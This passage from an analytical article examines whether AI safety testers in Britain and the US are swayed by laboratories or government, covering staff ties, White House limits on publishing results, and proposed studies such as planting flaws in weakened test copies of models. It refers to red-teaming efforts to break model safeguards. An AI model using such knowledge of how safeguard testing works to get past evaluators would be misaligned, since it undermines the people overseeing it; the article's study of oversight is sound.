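The institute still decides which models and dangers to examine, how long to keep trying to break a model's safeguards, how to word a result and when to publish. Any of these decisions could favour a company. If Davies's team had given up on the OpenAI chatbot after five hours, it would have reported that the safeguards held. Readers could not have told whether the team stopped because it was sympathetic to OpenAI, was tired or had another model to test.

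On this evidence, the British institute depends heavily on the laboratories for access and experienced senior staff, much less for its test results, and not at all for its budget. It has used that independence to find faults in their products. It is unclear whether it would have found more, or reported them more bluntly, with different people and a legal right of access.

### Pressure from the White House

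The clearest interference with either body's work in 2026 came from government. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the US centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI. The White House also had the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre kept testing models and sharing results inside government.

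In July the administration left the centre out of a new programme for coordinating reports of cyber weaknesses. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that by November the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

Supporters of this change say it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. The industry would then influence what the centre publishes without any laboratory having to influence the testers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. If officials who agree with him decide what the centre may publish, it will matter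 little where its staff used to work.

The administration does not always take the industry's side. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models were unavailable for nearly three weeks. The US centre cannot block models itself, but it apparently tested one of these models days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. Transformer concludes that the evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended more on a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders.

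Companies have less reason to capture a testing body that cannot block a model, but someone else then decides whether to block it, possibly someone who knows less about AI and is easier for a company's chief executive to reach. The British institute seems better placed in this respect, because it works with the country's cyber security agency and Leung advises the prime minister directly. That closeness means its findings can influence decisions, but it would also make it easier for a future prime minister to put pressure on the institute.

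Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, objects to treating AI safety mainly as a national security matter. He told the Associated Press that this leaves decisions to officials who work in secret, and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. His complaint applies partly to Britain too, where the institute concentrates on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people's behaviour. These are close to the risks that the laboratories emphasise. They may also be the most serious, and an institute of 100 people has to choose which risks to study.

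Secrecy also makes it harder to check the laboratories. In his statement on joining OpenAI's board, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Americans who want to do this can no longer read the US centre's findings.

### How to measure leniency in the testers

An institute could check its testers for leniency much as researchers did with the SEC's staff. It would record which employees tested each model, where they had worked and which flaws they found. When outsiders later discovered a flaw that had been present during testing, the institute would check whether its testers had caught it. If former OpenAI employees missed more flaws than their colleagues did when testing OpenAI's models, but not when testing other companies' models, old loyalties or shared blind spots would be a likely explanation.

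A study would need about 250 known flaws, 125 in each group, to have a four in five chance of detecting a gap as large as the SEC's (32% of errors caught against about 17%) by the usual statistical standard. It would need more than that because flaws in the same model tend to resemble one another. The British institute might collect enough over several years, but the US centre probably could not, because its staff is much smaller.

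A faster method would be to plant the flaws. A laboratory could weaken the safeguards on a test copy of its model in ways that only a few people knew about, and the institute could have two teams test it for the same number of hours, one with a connection to that laboratory and one without. Because the institute would know what the flaws were, it would not have to wait for outsiders to find them. It could see whether the connected testers gave up sooner or described the same flaw more mildly. The institute would need the laboratory's cooperation, but it could repeat the exercise with several laboratories.

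To find out whether institutes soften their reports because they need access, researchers could compare an institute's assessments of models it needed permission to test with its assessments of models anyone can download. They would have to allow for real differences in safety, perhaps by having an outside panel read each report with the laboratory's name removed and check the wording against the test results. They could also compare the draft the laboratory saw with the published version, and check whether the laboratory offered its next model as early as before. The institutes and laboratories already hold most of these records, and researchers could do much of the comparison under a promise to keep dangerous details confidential.
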